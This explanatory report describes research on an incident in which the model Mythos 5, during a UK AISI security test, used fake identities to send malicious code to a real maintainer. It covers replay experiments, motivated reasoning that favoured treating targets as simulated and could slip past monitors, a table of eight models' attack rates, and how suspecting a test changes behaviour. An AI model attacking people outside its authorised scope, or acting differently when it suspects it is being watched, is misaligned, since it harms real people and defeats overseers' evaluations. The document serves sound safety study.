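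Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It may have wanted to solve the puzzle within the rules and mistaken real people for part of it, or it may have wanted the flag enough to knowingly attack a real person. Both explanations predict the same attack. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI didn't yet know to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

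Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged it about as serious as an earlier incident with the same model, and thought Mythos 5 had strayed somewhat less from its task this time because it had tried permitted methods first.

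XenoSpectrum also describes some AISI challenges whose instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. An ordinary challenge doesn't distinguish the goal of capturing the flag from the goal of capturing it within the rules, but these could, because the intended solution broke the rules. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. It may have taken the contradictory instructions for a mistake, though, so the result doesn't establish which goal it had.

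### Changing what the model had been told

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with different information to tell the two explanations apart. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the record from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, edited the summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated the results of the model's actions.

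In every version, the researchers replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the attack would affect real people, that the targets were outside the authorised scope, and that this route wouldn't lead to the flag. They ran each model 25 times with each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16. Separately, they asked the models whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within scope.

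About four clarifications were enough for Mythos 5 to answer, more often than not, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run, which suggests that a simple mistake about the target did not cause the attack.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the instruction clearly made a difference. This counts against the idea that the model would do anything for the flag, because it usually obeyed an explicit prohibition, even though it had ignored facts that should have led it not to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such limits would often come from the user or the system's instructions, so the test doesn't show how well a prohibition placed there would work.

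A replay can establish this kind of cause and effect because the researchers control what differs between runs. They couldn't tell from the original record alone what Mythos 5 would have done with better information. But the summary described an attack already under way and listed the next steps, so the other models started with a plan that Mythos 5 had made. The replays therefore test what makes a model abandon a plan, not what makes it form one.

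Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack even when they said, in answer to a question, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

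### Beliefs that suit the goal

Mythos 5 often gave reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, but many of them were worthless as evidence. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project. Many human developers keep such files, so the file is no more likely if the maintainer is simulated and should leave the probabilities unchanged, like a step forward in the corridor. In 34% of answers, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which supports its conclusion only if the attack was already part of the exercise.

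Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, and every one favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. If the errors were careless, some would probably have favoured the view that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

As the attack went on, Mythos 5 also stated more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, even with all 16 clarifications in the summary. The researchers had another model judge what Mythos 5 had observed along the way. That model judged the observations to be evidence against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence for a link in only one.

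Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. It complicates inferring goals and beliefs together, because inverse planning usually treats an agent's beliefs as the result of what it has seen. If the goal also shapes the beliefs, a sincere mistake can look the same in the record as one that serves the goal. The paper also cites Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident, in which the company's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's invalid reasoning made it seem acceptable.

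The researchers suspect that training favoured conclusions that help a model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supports them. Their evidence is indirect because they had no detailed information about the training. The explanation would resemble the one for CoinRun. If every target in training is simulated, a model that checks whether its target is real gets no more reward than one that assumes the target is simulated.

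### When a model suspects a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated challenges to see whether the incident was a one-off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test's scope, and the most common obstacle given in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going ahead |
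|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but their stated reasons suggest that GPT-5.5 would be more likely to attack if attacking were easier. This inference depends on the stated reasons being accurate, which the researchers couldn't verify.

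A model that notices something artificial about its situation can distort the results in either direction. If it thinks its target is simulated, it may do things it wouldn't do to a real person. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do outside a simulation. The researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays for this reason. If a model instead suspects that someone is testing its conduct, it may behave better than usual. In earlier simulations by Anthropic, a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real.

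Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test of conduct in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models considered this much more often and attacked far less. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test.

More runs don't necessarily resolve this. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. But a model that suspected a test in 99% of runs, never attacked in those, and attacked in half of the others would have a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without an attack. If it suspected a test every time, it would never attack, and no number of runs could distinguish it from one that wouldn't attack even when it suspected nothing.

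A model's statement that it is in a simulation isn't a reliable guide either. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of signs of such awareness in 0.76% of traffic from real internal use of its models. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

Researchers can also look for awareness of a test inside the model instead of relying on what it writes. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that internal signs of awareness were linked to a choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An observer would need that estimate to correct for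 the effect.
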